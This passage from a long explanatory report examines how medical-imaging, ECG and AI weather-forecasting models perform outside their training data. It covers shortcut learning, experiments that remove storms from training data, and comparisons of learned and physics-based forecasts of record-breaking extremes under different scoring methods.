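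DeGrave and colleagues confirmed that networks can recognise the direction of the X-ray and the patient's sex in new hospitals, so a shortcut based on either could still work there. They also found that positive and negative patients differed in posture in the same way in both datasets. They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of disease. Half of the performance had disappeared in external validation, and some of the other half probably came from shortcuts too. They didn't measure how much, so an external AUROC of 0.70 to 0.76 is best read as an upper limit on how well the networks detected COVID-19 from signs of disease.

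### A score that is too good

In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained one network to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoid drinking beer, and another to predict whether they avoid refried beans. The AUROCs were 0.73 and 0.63. The X-rays reveal things about the patient and the clinic that correlate with what people eat and drink, even though diet itself isn't visible in a knee. Processing the images was not enough to remove these clues.

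An AUROC of 0.73 would be unremarkable for pneumonia, but it is far too high for predicting beer drinking from an X-ray, so the problem is clear even without external validation. The COVID-19 networks' AUROC of 0.99 on the Valencia images was also too high to be explained by signs of disease in the lungs, though this was easier to miss. Some patients with a positive laboratory test have nothing visible on their X-ray, and a network that relied only on signs of disease would have to miss many of them.

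This check is easy, but it only works if we have a firm idea of what an image can contain. Researchers who claim that a network has found something no doctor can see have given up that idea, so they especially need the other tests.

### Larger pretraining and the hearts of young footballers

The COVID-19 networks were trained on a large collection of everyday photographs before they were trained on X-rays, but this did not protect them. Janizek told Physics World that the network's design had made little difference, while better data had made a large difference. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) notes that more data does not necessarily help.

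Pretraining on millions of medical records might do better, but it doesn't necessarily remove the shortcut. Developers have pretrained "foundation models" this way on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. These models learn general patterns, and researchers then fine-tune them, training them further on a smaller labelled set for a particular task. If the label correlates with the hospital in that smaller set, the model can still learn to predict the label from the hospital, and a model that represents recordings in more detail may identify the hospital more easily.

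In *ECG foundation models for cardiovascular screening*, Goelz, Lang and colleagues (2026) tested three of these models on 43 male professional footballers in Munich, whose average age was 20. The models' developers had pretrained them on between about 700,000 and 10.8 million ECGs. Before testing, Goelz and colleagues fine-tuned all three on 87,662 ECGs from people in China, Germany and the United States, whose average age was 59.

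| Model | Held-out patients | Patients in Brazil | Footballers | Fall, held-out to footballers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG-FM | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.169 |
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.214 |
| ECGFounder | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.129 |

The figures are AUROCs averaged over six diagnoses for Brazil and ten for the footballers. The models performed no worse in Brazil, although none of the fine-tuning data came from there. (HuBERT-ECG's pretraining data included Brazilian recordings, but without diagnoses.) A new country and new equipment alone are therefore unlikely to explain the worse results for the footballers.

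Hard training slows the resting pulse and alters the heart's electrical signal in ways that would suggest disease in a 60-year-old. Goelz and colleagues think this explains at least part of the fall. They doubt that youth alone is responsible, because such models have scored 0.88 to 0.90 on children. But those scores are also well below 0.97, so they don't rule out an effect of age. Testing on a more uniform group may also explain some of the fall.

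Labelling explains another part. A single cardiologist diagnosed the footballers, and the team translated the diagnoses into the categories of the training data. None of the three models flagged any of the 17 men labelled "bradycardia", a slow heartbeat, yet they flagged 89% to 94% of the 18 men labelled "sinus bradycardia", a slow heartbeat with an otherwise normal rhythm. The models could evidently detect a slow pulse, but only 0.3% of the training records had the label "bradycardia", compared with 40% of the footballers. Similarly, the models missed all 18 cases with the general label "bundle branch block", a fault in the heart's wiring, although they detected some of the more specific types.

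Without those two labels and three others that each applied to only one or two footballers, the average AUROCs on the remaining five are 0.87, 0.82 and 0.87. This rough calculation on 43 people suggests that much of the fall came from how the labels were used, but that some of it was a real loss in performance.

Nobody has tested whether a shortcut contributed. Goelz and colleagues defined the shift by the fall in performance and did not analyse which features of the recordings the models used. Researchers could, for example, slow down a healthy recording and check whether the predicted diseases change with the pulse. A second cardiologist's diagnoses would be just as useful, because they would show how far two experts agree on these men.

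The study tested no model without pretraining, so we can't tell from it how much pretraining helped. The nearest comparison is a separate study by Palermi and colleagues, cited by Goelz and colleagues, in which conventional networks trained on hospital patients fell from 0.85–0.92 to about 0.70 on athletes. The foundation models ended up higher, at 0.73–0.84, but they also started higher and fell by similar amounts.

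## Weather models tested on storms removed from their training data

The footballers differed from the training patients in several ways at once, so nobody could say how much each difference mattered. Weather researchers have run a more controlled test by removing only one kind of storm from a system's training data and then testing the system on storms of that kind. Unlike the medical cases, weather forecasting also has a well-developed causal model that predicts the same quantities as the systems fitted to past data.

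### Two ways to compute the weather

A physics-based forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes and starts from an estimate of the current pressure, temperature, wind and humidity in each. A computer uses the equations of motion and heat to calculate the values a few minutes later, and repeats this until it reaches the day being forecast. This is a causal model in the sense used here, because a researcher can change one value, such as the sea temperature, and use the equations to calculate the consequences.

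Physics-based models also depend on experience to some extent, although the range of past weather doesn't limit them. A thundercloud can be smaller than one of a model's boxes, so developers represent the combined effect of clouds with approximate formulas, which they tune, instead of calculating it from basic physics. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 studies, points out that formulas that suit most conditions may do worse in extreme ones.

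A learned forecast replaces the equations with a neural network. FourCastNet, from the chip maker Nvidia, takes 20 atmospheric variables on a global grid and gives their values six hours later:

state in six hours = network(state now).

Feeding the result back into the network gives the state after 12 hours, and 20 steps make a five-day forecast. To train the network, developers adjust its internal numbers until its outputs match what followed each past state. They usually take these past states from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and typically use the years since 1979. ECMWF made ERA5 by running a physics-based model and correcting it with observations. So although FourCastNet contains no equations of the atmosphere, it learned from data that a causal model helped produce.

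Learned models run thousands of times faster than physics-based ones, and on average they are now at least as accurate. Messori and colleagues report that GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, beat ECMWF's main single forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. The comparison is unusually direct because both kinds of model forecast the same weather, the outcome is known within days, and the forecast doesn't affect the weather.

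### Forecasts of Category 5 storms without strong storms in training

The idea of removing part of the training data is older than these models. Messori and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment with a well-known set of three equations that behaves chaotically, like the weather. A neural network reproduced the system almost perfectly when trained on all of its behaviour, but did very poorly on any part that the researchers had left out of the training data.

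In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did the same with real weather. Tropical cyclones, known as hurricanes in the Atlantic and typhoons in the western Pacific, range from Category 1 to Category 5. Stronger storms have lower air pressure at the centre, measured in hectopascals (hPa). The researchers trained FourCastNet on five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015.

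| Version | Removed from the training data | Forecasts for Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | nothing | reach Category 5, but somewhat too weak |
| No strong storms | every snapshot with a tropical pressure below 988 hPa | barely get below 980 hPa |
| Random removal | as many other snapshots, at the same times of year | like the full version |
| None in the western Pacific | strong storms in that basin only | below 970 hPa for many storms there |
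| None in the North Atlantic | strong storms in that basin only | below 970 hPa for many storms there |

The 988 hPa limit corresponds roughly to Categories 3 to 5, and applying it everywhere removed a quarter of the data. The random-removal version shows whether having less data causes the failure. The team trained each version five times from different random starting values and tested all 25 networks on the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa in ERA5, roughly Category 5.

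One of the test storms was Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds increased by 140 km/h in a day. The version trained on all the data and the version trained with random data removed both forecast this about a day late, and Lee's central pressure fell below 970 hPa in nearly all of their runs. In every run of the version trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first, then slowly recovered, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster relying on that version would have expected a moderate Category 3 hurricane, and nothing in the output would have shown that anything was wrong.

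The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast began before the storm reached 988 hPa, this version predicted its strengthening fairly well for about a day, then predicted almost no further strengthening near the limit of its training data. When the storm was already past the limit at the start of the forecast, this version weakened it towards values found in the training data. A few runs reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

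The usual tests would not have exposed this. The version trained without strong storms was about as accurate as the other two for global weather, tropical weather, Category 1 and 2 storms, and the paths of the Category 5 storms. Scores on the usual tests, like those on a random held-out test in medicine, come almost entirely from familiar cases.

The researchers also checked whether the networks had learned a basic physical relation. Outside the layer of air near the ground, the inward push of pressure in a tropical cyclone roughly balances the outward effects of the circling wind and the Earth's rotation:

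g × (slope of a pressure surface) = V²/r + f × V,

where g is gravity, V the wind speed, r the distance from the centre and f a number that depends on latitude. The storms in ERA5 satisfy this equation. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts did not, and the full version was no better in this respect than the one without strong storms. The full version could therefore forecast Category 5 storms much better without being any more faithful to this part of the physics. What it had was examples of strong storms.

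Sun and colleagues' experiment shows that FourCastNet gets much worse without relevant experience. It does not show how much better a causal model would have done, because they did not run a physics-based model on the 20 storms. No one retuned a physics-based model's cloud formulas with strong storms left out either, which would have been the equivalent test.

### Strong storms from another ocean

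The versions with strong storms removed from the training data in only one basin did far better. Each correctly forecast that every Category 5 storm tested in its basin would strengthen. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the version trained without strong storms from that basin did about as well as the full one. This surprised the researchers, because the inputs indirectly reveal the location, and a network could have learned that strong storms don't occur in that part of the ocean.

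The version trained without strong tropical cyclones from any region still had examples of very low pressure in its training data, but they came from mid-latitude storms. Those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from heat released by condensing water, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two. Examples of low pressure helped only if they came from storms that worked in the same way.

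The comparison between basins is somewhat uneven. About 51% of the snapshots removed in the global version involved western Pacific storms and about 9% involved North Atlantic storms, so both single-basin versions kept many examples of strong storms. Their remaining errors may come from having fewer examples rather than from the change of ocean.

In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a model can forecast an event stronger than any recorded at a place. It can extrapolate from weaker events, or it can apply what it learned from equally strong events of the same kind elsewhere, which they call translocation. Both can produce the same correct forecast, so a good forecast of a record-breaking local event doesn't show which method the model used.

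### Rain in Dubai

On 16 April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that 144 mm fell at Dubai Airport in 24 hours, about a year and a half of normal rain. In ERA5, average rainfall over a 100 km square around the city reached 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest value there in the models' training data was 33 mm.

Five days ahead, GraphCast and ECMWF's own learned model, AIFS, both forecast a peak above 50 mm. This looks like extrapolation, but the training data contained many storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more. (ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event well, so the case doesn't favour either kind.)

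To test whether GraphCast had relied on those other storms, the researchers trained it further on altered data in which no storm of this type outside Dubai brought more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours. They left Dubai's own records unchanged. The new forecast for Dubai peaked just above 30 mm. It still predicted the winds and pressures correctly, and the model's global accuracy barely changed.

This supports translocation, but less firmly than removing the storms would have. The altered data kept very moist, vigorous storms but falsely paired them with only 30 mm of rain. Even if GraphCast had learned a general relation between moisture and rain and could have extended it beyond 33 mm, these false examples would have spoiled that relation, and the forecast would have dropped in the same way. Sun and colleagues accept that a clear demonstration requires training from scratch without the storms,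 which they considered too expensive for GraphCast. They also don't rule out that such models can extrapolate a little.

A model can forecast extremes too low for reasons unrelated to novelty. GraphCast predicted peaks of only 30 to 60 mm for five storms that brought 90 mm or more, although its training data included similar storms with up to 126 mm. The rarity of such storms may explain this, but so may the use of squared error to score the network in training. Suppose 100 mm of rain will fall on one of two towns, with equal chances. A forecast of 100 mm for one town and none for the other has an average squared error, summed over both, of 10,000. A forecast of 50 mm for each has an error of 5,000, although it is certain to be wrong for both. Training on squared error therefore favours smooth, weak forecasts whenever the location of the rain is uncertain.

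FuXi, a third learned model, forecast a peak of about 25 mm five days before the Dubai storm and 44 mm one day before, which is above the local training maximum. The storm was equally unprecedented on both days, so most of the shortfall in the five-day forecast probably came from smoothing.

### Position and intensity in 178 cyclones

Newer learned models reduce the smoothing by producing many different forecasts, called an ensemble, instead of a single one. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared three of these models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones that reached at least Category 1. The three were GenCast and FGN from Google DeepMind and FourCastNet 3 from Nvidia. The comparison used 49 or 50 forecasts per model for each storm.

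The score for each position forecast comes from a smooth probability map made from the ensemble's predicted positions. It is the negative logarithm of the map's value at the storm's real position, so a lower score is better. Unlike the error of the average position, this score reflects whether an ensemble splits between two possible paths.

| Storms | Model | Average position score | Beat the physics-based ensemble |
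|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–23 | GenCast | 13.31 | in 68% of storms |
| 2021–23 | FourCastNet 3 | 13.39 | in 58% |
| 2021–23 | ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | 13.49 | – |
| 2025 | FGN | 12.13 | in about 90% |
| 2025 | GenCast, updated version | 12.55 | in 78% |
| 2025 | ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | 13.06 | – |

The difference of 0.93 between FGN and the physics-based ensemble in 2025 means that FGN typically assigned about two and a half times as much probability to the real position. GenCast's lead of 0.18 in 2021–23 meant only 1.2 times as much. FGN was also better at predicting the locations of the strongest wind and lowest pressure.

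The learned models did worse on intensity. In 2025, both underestimated peak winds for much of the forecast period, while the physics-based ensemble's average stayed within 10% of the reference. The learned models' ensembles also had too little spread. If 49 forecasts represent the uncertainty correctly, the real value should fall outside their range about 4% of the time, but it did so more often. The physics-based ensemble had too much spread in 2025.

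Part of the weakness in the winds may come from the training data. ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, and the storms forecast by FGN and GenCast resembled those in ERA5 even after the models were trained further on more accurate data. But stronger winds still went with lower pressure almost as closely as in the reference data. The rank correlation, which a general underestimate doesn't affect, was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, against −0.88 for the reference data.

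If the records are the problem, better ones should help. The training data for Google's learned model WeatherNext Cyclones also included a dedicated cyclone database. Its developers report in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* that it forecasts intensity better than HAFS, a specialised physics-based model, despite using a much coarser grid. Another remedy is to combine the two kinds of model. Messori and colleagues describe a Chinese system that steers a physics-based model towards FuXi's large-scale winds, which combines FuXi's better storm tracks with the physics-based model's better intensity forecasts.

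Chalumeau and colleagues chose 178 storms that had actually become cyclones, so the test didn't penalise models for forecasting cyclones that never formed. The position scores also leave out forecasts in which the tracking software didn't find the storm, and storms that appeared in too few forecasts. The researchers cite a conflicting result from TCBench, another 2026 benchmark, in which a US physics-based ensemble predicted storm tracks better than the learned ensembles.

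### Recent storms and missing kinds of storm

Success on the 2025 storms is consistent with the removal experiment. Those storms were new to the models, but the training data went back decades and included many other strong tropical cyclones. FourCastNet also forecast Category 5 storms fairly well when it had trained on strong ones.

Good position forecasts are especially weak evidence against the experiment's finding. Even the version of FourCastNet trained without strong storms forecast the tracks well, because a cyclone's path depends mainly on the large-scale winds around it, which are not rare. But some paths are unusual. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that the learned model Pangu-Weather forecast cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall from 2020 to 2024, but did worse on rare sudden turns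 such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

The next Category 5 hurricane will probably resemble storms in the training data of the models now in use, so the removal experiment does not show that they will miss it. The experiment tested only one older model, which produces a single forecast at a time. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to share its limitation because they learn in essentially the same way, but they didn't retrain any of them. The weak winds in the 2025 forecasts don't confirm that expectation, since smoothing and ERA5's own weak winds could produce them even in a model trained on plenty of similar storms. To find out whether newer models share the limitation, someone would have to retrain FGN or GenCast without strong storms and test its intensity forecasts.

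### The cost of removal, and its artificial gap

When researchers remove storms from a network's training data, they know what is missing, can choose how much to take out, and can compare the network with an otherwise identical one trained with those storms included. They rarely have this control with real events. After the Dubai storm, for example, they had to search decades of data to find out what was new about it.

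Removing storms from the training data means retraining the model. Each of the 25 networks took about a week to train on four high-end processors, and the team chose FourCastNet partly because larger models need much more computing. Further training of a finished model, as in the Dubai experiment, needs less, but it can't guarantee that the model forgets what it has already learned.

The gap in the data was also wider than most that forecasters will face. The network was trained on storms no stronger than Category 2 and tested on Category 5, whereas a real record storm may be only slightly stronger than the previous one. The network's failure therefore doesn't show how far beyond its training data a network can safely be used. Repeating the experiment with limits of 980 and 975 hPa would give some idea.

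The new situations that weather models face in use are often familiar weather in an unusual order. In 2025, the monsoon reached southern India very early and then stalled for more than two weeks. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) reports that AIFS and NeuralGCM, which combines physics with machine learning, both forecast the early rain and the dry spell that followed. India's agriculture ministry was sending forecasts based on the two models to about 38 million farmers. The records contain many periods of heavy rain and many dry spells, so a test that removes one kind of extreme would have been little help in predicting how the models would handle this season. The result covers only one season, though, and the researchers had chosen these models for the project.

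For storms with no precedent anywhere, Sun and colleagues suggest using physics-based models to generate artificial examples and adding them to the training data. A causal model would then supply the examples missing from the records. They caution that nobody yet knows how to place such storms in realistic global weather without making the forecasts worse. Researchers could test the idea by adding artificial strong storms to the training data from which the real ones were removed, then checking whether the forecasts for the 20 real Category 5 storms recover.

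## Weather models and record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Real weather offers a related test without any retraining, because every year some places have weather more extreme than any in their records. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) divided the land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, and counted any later value beyond these limits as a record. In 2020, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

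There are far fewer separate events, because a heatwave that covers a thousand cells for three days is counted thousands of times. Weather that sets a record in one place may also be familiar somewhere else, as the rain in Dubai was.

The team compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. All four give a single value for each place and time instead of a range of possibilities. The team scored them by root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight. Over the whole of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi beat HRES on temperature at most lead times, and all three learned models beat it on wind. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The 2018 results showed the same pattern.

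The learned models also predicted too few records, while HRES predicted roughly the right number. In forecasts two days ahead, the learned models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the old record was broken. They predicted temperatures that were too low for record heat and too high for record cold. Zhang and colleagues say the models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

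They give the standard argument for causal models, that the equations of physics still hold when weather breaks past records, whereas a learned model essentially interpolates between past weather patterns. The study first appeared in August 2025 as a preprint, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, and drew press attention when a journal published it. Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* quotes Sebastian Engelke, a co-author, as saying that AI models are "relatively constrained to the range" of their training data. In a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026), he calls physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events.

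### Why a perfect average looks too cold

As the example of rain on one of two towns showed, training a model to minimize squared error pushes its forecast of a single value towards the average of the possible outcomes, which is less extreme than many of them.

Suppose that everything known two days ahead leaves tomorrow's-but-one temperature uncertain, with a normal distribution around 39 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. The old record is 40 °C. The best single forecast is 39, and over all such days it is neither too warm nor too cold on average. Now keep only the days on which the temperature passed some threshold. Their average temperature is

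39 + φ(a) ÷ (1 − Φ(a)),

where a is the threshold's distance above 39 in standard deviations, φ(a) is the height of the normal curve at that point and Φ(a) is the share of outcomes below it.

| Days kept | Share of all days | Average outcome | Apparent error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 39.0 °C | none |
| Above 40 °C | 16% | 40.5 °C | 1.5 too cold |
| Above 41 °C | 2.3% | 41.4 °C | 2.4 too cold |
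| Above 42 °C | 0.13% | 42.3 °C | 3.3 too cold |

The forecast has no cap and could not be improved, yet it looks too cold, by an amount that grows almost linearly. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that, for a given state of knowledge, an ideal average forecast underpredicts the outcomes above a threshold, and that raising the threshold never reduces the underprediction. The growing errors that Zhang and colleagues took as strong evidence of an extrapolation problem could therefore appear without one.

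Selecting cases by their outcome also rewards bad forecasts. A forecaster who said 40.5 every day would have a typical error of 0.4 on the days above 40, compared with 1.6 for the perfect average. Over all days, the constant forecast would have the larger typical error, 1.8 compared with 1.0. If people examine forecasts only after a disaster, a forecaster's safest strategy is to predict disasters constantly, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

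Zhang and colleagues knew about this and ran further checks. In one, they selected the cases in which HRES and an operational version of GraphCast had both forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still had smaller errors. In another, they varied how extreme a forecast had to be to count as predicting a record. For the same share of alarms that proved correct, HRES predicted more of the records that occurred.

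The dilemma explains why an average looks too cold on record days, but not why HRES looks better. Suppose HRES gave one random possibility from the same distribution around 39. On the days above 40, its forecasts would still average 39, because a random draw carries no information about which days those will be. The scatter in its forecasts would raise their typical error on those days to 1.9, so HRES would do worse than the perfect average even on those days. Since HRES did better, either it had more information about where records would fall, or it had a general tendency towards extreme values, or the learned forecasts fell short of a perfect average.

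### Scores for rare events

To avoid the dilemma, a test has to include the days when no record was broken. Researchers can do this by averaging the Brier score over all days, where the score is the squared difference between the stated probability of a record and the outcome.

The Brier score ignores how far the temperature went past the record. The threshold-weighted CRPS (continuous ranked probability score) takes this into account by applying the same calculation to every temperature z above the record and adding up the results:

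score = ∫ (stated probability of exceeding z − outcome for z)² dz, from the record upwards,

where the outcome for z is 1 if the temperature exceeded z and 0 if it did not. As with the Brier score, lower is better. Here are two forecasters facing a record of 40 °C, one expecting about 41 and the other about 39, each with a standard deviation of 1.

| | Expects 41 °C | Expects 39 °C |
|---|---|---|
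| Stated chance of a record | 84% | 16% |
| Brier score if it reaches 43 °C | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Brier score if no record falls | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Threshold-weighted score if it reaches 43 °C | 1.45 | 2.84 |
| Threshold-weighted score if no record falls | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Both scores penalize bold forecasters for false alarms and cautious ones for missed records. Because the scores are proper, boldness or caution helps in the long run only if the probabilities are right. But records are rare, so days without one can dominate the average.

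Single-valued forecasts don't include probabilities. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) recalibrated such forecasts by estimating probabilities from what was observed after each forecast value in a given grid cell. If 40 °C often followed a forecast of 38 °C, the recalibrated forecast gives 40 °C a substantial probability. The method assumes only that a higher forecast should not mean lower temperatures. After recalibration, GraphCast beat HRES on the records of 2020 for every variable, type of record and lead time. GraphCast's forecasts therefore contained useful information about records even where the forecast values were too low.

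The researchers fitted this recalibration to the same 2020 outcomes on which they scored it, which no real forecaster could do. It can give probability only to values among those outcomes, so it could allow for an unprecedented temperature only because that temperature had already occurred. In a stricter check, they fitted the recalibration for Pangu-Weather and HRES to 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2020. The ranking of the two models stayed largely the same at the 99th percentile, but at more extreme thresholds, both generally fell further short of their scores from the 2020 fit.

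### Learned ensembles in the heat of 2022

The probability of breaking a record can be estimated from the share of an ensemble's forecasts that exceed it. If 10 of 50 forecasts do, the probability is about 20%. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one over land in 2022. The learned ensembles are WeatherNext 2 (called FGN in the cyclone comparison) and WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast). The paper also tests a corrected version of the physics-based ensemble, with the average and spread adjusted for each grid cell using forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

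| Ensemble | Heat records above every member | Brier score for records, three days ahead | Records observed per record forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | – | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 14% better | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% better | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% better | 0.97 |

On 19 July 2022, for example, London was hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble had forecast, both 36 and 12 hours ahead. The learned ensembles, especially WeatherGen, had assigned substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one.

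The share of records above every ensemble member is calculated only from days when a record was broken, so it favors ensembles that predict records too often, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. The corrected ensemble does well on this measure partly for that reason. The Brier score doesn't have this problem, and on it the learned ensembles do better than both versions of the physics-based ensemble.

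The correction adds a few numbers per grid cell, fitted to past errors, and no new physics. It removed most of the complete misses, so many of those misses probably came from local bias and too little ensemble spread rather than from an inability to simulate unprecedented heat. Although the ensemble uses a physics-based causal model, its probabilities still had to be corrected using past outcomes before they were usable.

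Wessel and colleagues say HRES did well in the earlier study because a single physical run is not pulled towards the average. The random-draw example shows that this can't be the whole explanation. They also report that HRES was above the average of the physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of heat records, whereas a random member of a reliable ensemble would be above it about half the time. HRES may have had better information about local heat, perhaps from its finer grid, or the ensemble's forecasts may have been too cool.

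### Further beyond the record

Wessel and colleagues measured records against data from 1979 to 2017, but Van Velthoven and colleagues report that WeatherNext 2's developers trained the version used for 2022 on data through 2021. Some of the "records" may therefore have been within the range of local values in its training data. The version of GraphCast that Zhang and colleagues tested on 2020 has the same problem, since its training data ran to 2019.

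Van Velthoven and colleagues used ERA5 records from 1979 to 2021 instead. They tested WeatherNext 2 and three other learned ensembles (ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a lightweight version of GenCast) on a coarser grid. They moved the threshold beyond the old record in steps of the local standard deviation, which measures how much the month's extreme usually varies from year to year. The table compares the threshold-weighted scores of the learned ensembles' two-day forecasts with those of the physics-based ensemble.

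| Type of record | At the old record | Two standard deviations beyond | Cases that far beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, all four | 18–34% better | 55–62% better | 28 |
| Cold, all four | 34–41% better | 20–42% better | 203 |
| Wind, all except GenCast-mini | 16–19% better | still better | 200 |
| Wind, GenCast-mini | 29% worse | 37% worse | 200 |

The learned models' advantage on heat grew, whereas it should have shrunk if they could not forecast temperatures beyond the old record. It also grew in forecasts ten days ahead, from 2–10% to 26–46%. In wind forecasts ten days ahead, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 had no advantage left at two standard deviations and were about 5% worse.

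The heat result is weaker than the percentages suggest. The score has two parts, one from cases that passed the threshold and one from cases that did not. With the threshold at the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain came from cases that did not break the record, as did 54% to 58% of the other models' gains. With the threshold two standard deviations above the record, the physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so another ensemble could score much better just by predicting it less often.

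Avoiding false alarms takes skill, but it doesn't show that a model can forecast record heat when it comes. On the 28 cases of record heat that did occur, WeatherNext 2's forecasts scored 18% worse than the physics-based ones. That comparison is also biased, because selecting cases by outcome favours an ensemble that predicts extreme heat too often. The 28 cases are combinations of grid cell and time, so they may come from only a handful of heatwaves.

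The cold records are better evidence against a ceiling. For cases that occurred two standard deviations beyond the old record, all four learned ensembles had lower threshold-weighted errors than the physics-based ensemble. WeatherNext 2's error averaged 0.38 °C, compared with 0.74 °C for the physics-based ensemble. These cases may also come from only a few separate cold spells, since the cold records of 2022 were concentrated in South America and the neighbouring Pacific.

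### Two versions of the same weather

Wessel and colleagues found that the physics-based ensemble predicted too few heat records in 2022, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted far too many extreme ones. The two studies used different grids, baselines and thresholds, and also different data on the actual weather.

Nobody measures the temperature in every grid cell, so researchers compare forecasts with a reconstruction. One such reconstruction, ERA5, comes from an older version of ECMWF's physics-based model with grid cells about 31 km wide. Another, the HRES analysis, is the estimate of the atmosphere from which each HRES forecast starts, and comes from a newer version with cells about 9 km wide. The HRES analysis represents mountains and coasts in more detail, so the two can differ at the same place every day of the year. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of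 record heat in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested how much this matters using the single-valued forecasts for 2020. They kept the forecasts and the set of ERA5 records fixed and changed only the data they measured the errors against. The figures are typical errors two days ahead, in °C for temperature and metres per second for wind.

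| Records | Errors measured against | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Heat | HRES analysis | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| Cold | ERA5 | 2.51 | 2.00 | 2.26 | 1.91 |
| Cold | HRES analysis | 1.25 | 1.69 | 1.70 | 1.69 |
| Wind | ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind | HRES analysis | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

For record heat and cold, HRES ranks last when forecasts are scored against ERA5 and first when the same forecasts are scored against HRES's own analysis. The learned models were trained on ERA5 and reproduce its biases, while HRES reproduces those of its own analysis. The ranking also reverses on ordinary days. For record wind, HRES has the smallest error against either reference.

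Zhang and colleagues first evaluated the learned models against ERA5, and HRES against its own analysis. This common practice is meant to avoid penalizing a model for differences between the two datasets, but it also means that the models were tested on different records. They repeated the comparison using operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, with the HRES analysis as the reference for all models, and HRES again performed better. The table shows why this result does not settle the question for temperature.

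Van Velthoven and colleagues also compared the models on heat cases in which both GraphCast and HRES had predicted a record. Selecting cases by forecast avoids the forecaster's dilemma, but the ranking still depends on which dataset is treated as the true weather. GraphCast had the smaller typical error against ERA5 (1.07, versus 1.31 for HRES) but the larger one against the HRES analysis (1.09, versus 0.90).

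The learned ensembles' scores are no less sensitive to the choice of reference data. WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen lost most of their advantage on record heat when Wessel and colleagues scored them against ERA5 instead of the HRES analysis, and at some times of day the physics-based ensemble then had the better Brier score. An earlier GenCast trained only on ERA5 led clearly when scored against ERA5 but did worst against the HRES analysis.

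For a more independent test, Wessel and colleagues compared the forecasts with temperatures measured at 5,778 weather stations, defining records by each station's own history. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. WeatherGen's was 7% and 16% better. The stations are not fully independent, because both reconstructions use their readings, but the learned models did not train on them directly.

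This is the best evidence that the learned ensembles' advantage on heat is real. Still, every system did poorly at individual stations. Half of the station records were above all members of the learned ensembles, and 62% to 63% were above all members of the physics-based one. A grid cell averages over a wide area, which may explain part of this. Neither team ran a similar station check for cold or wind.

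### Misses and false alarms

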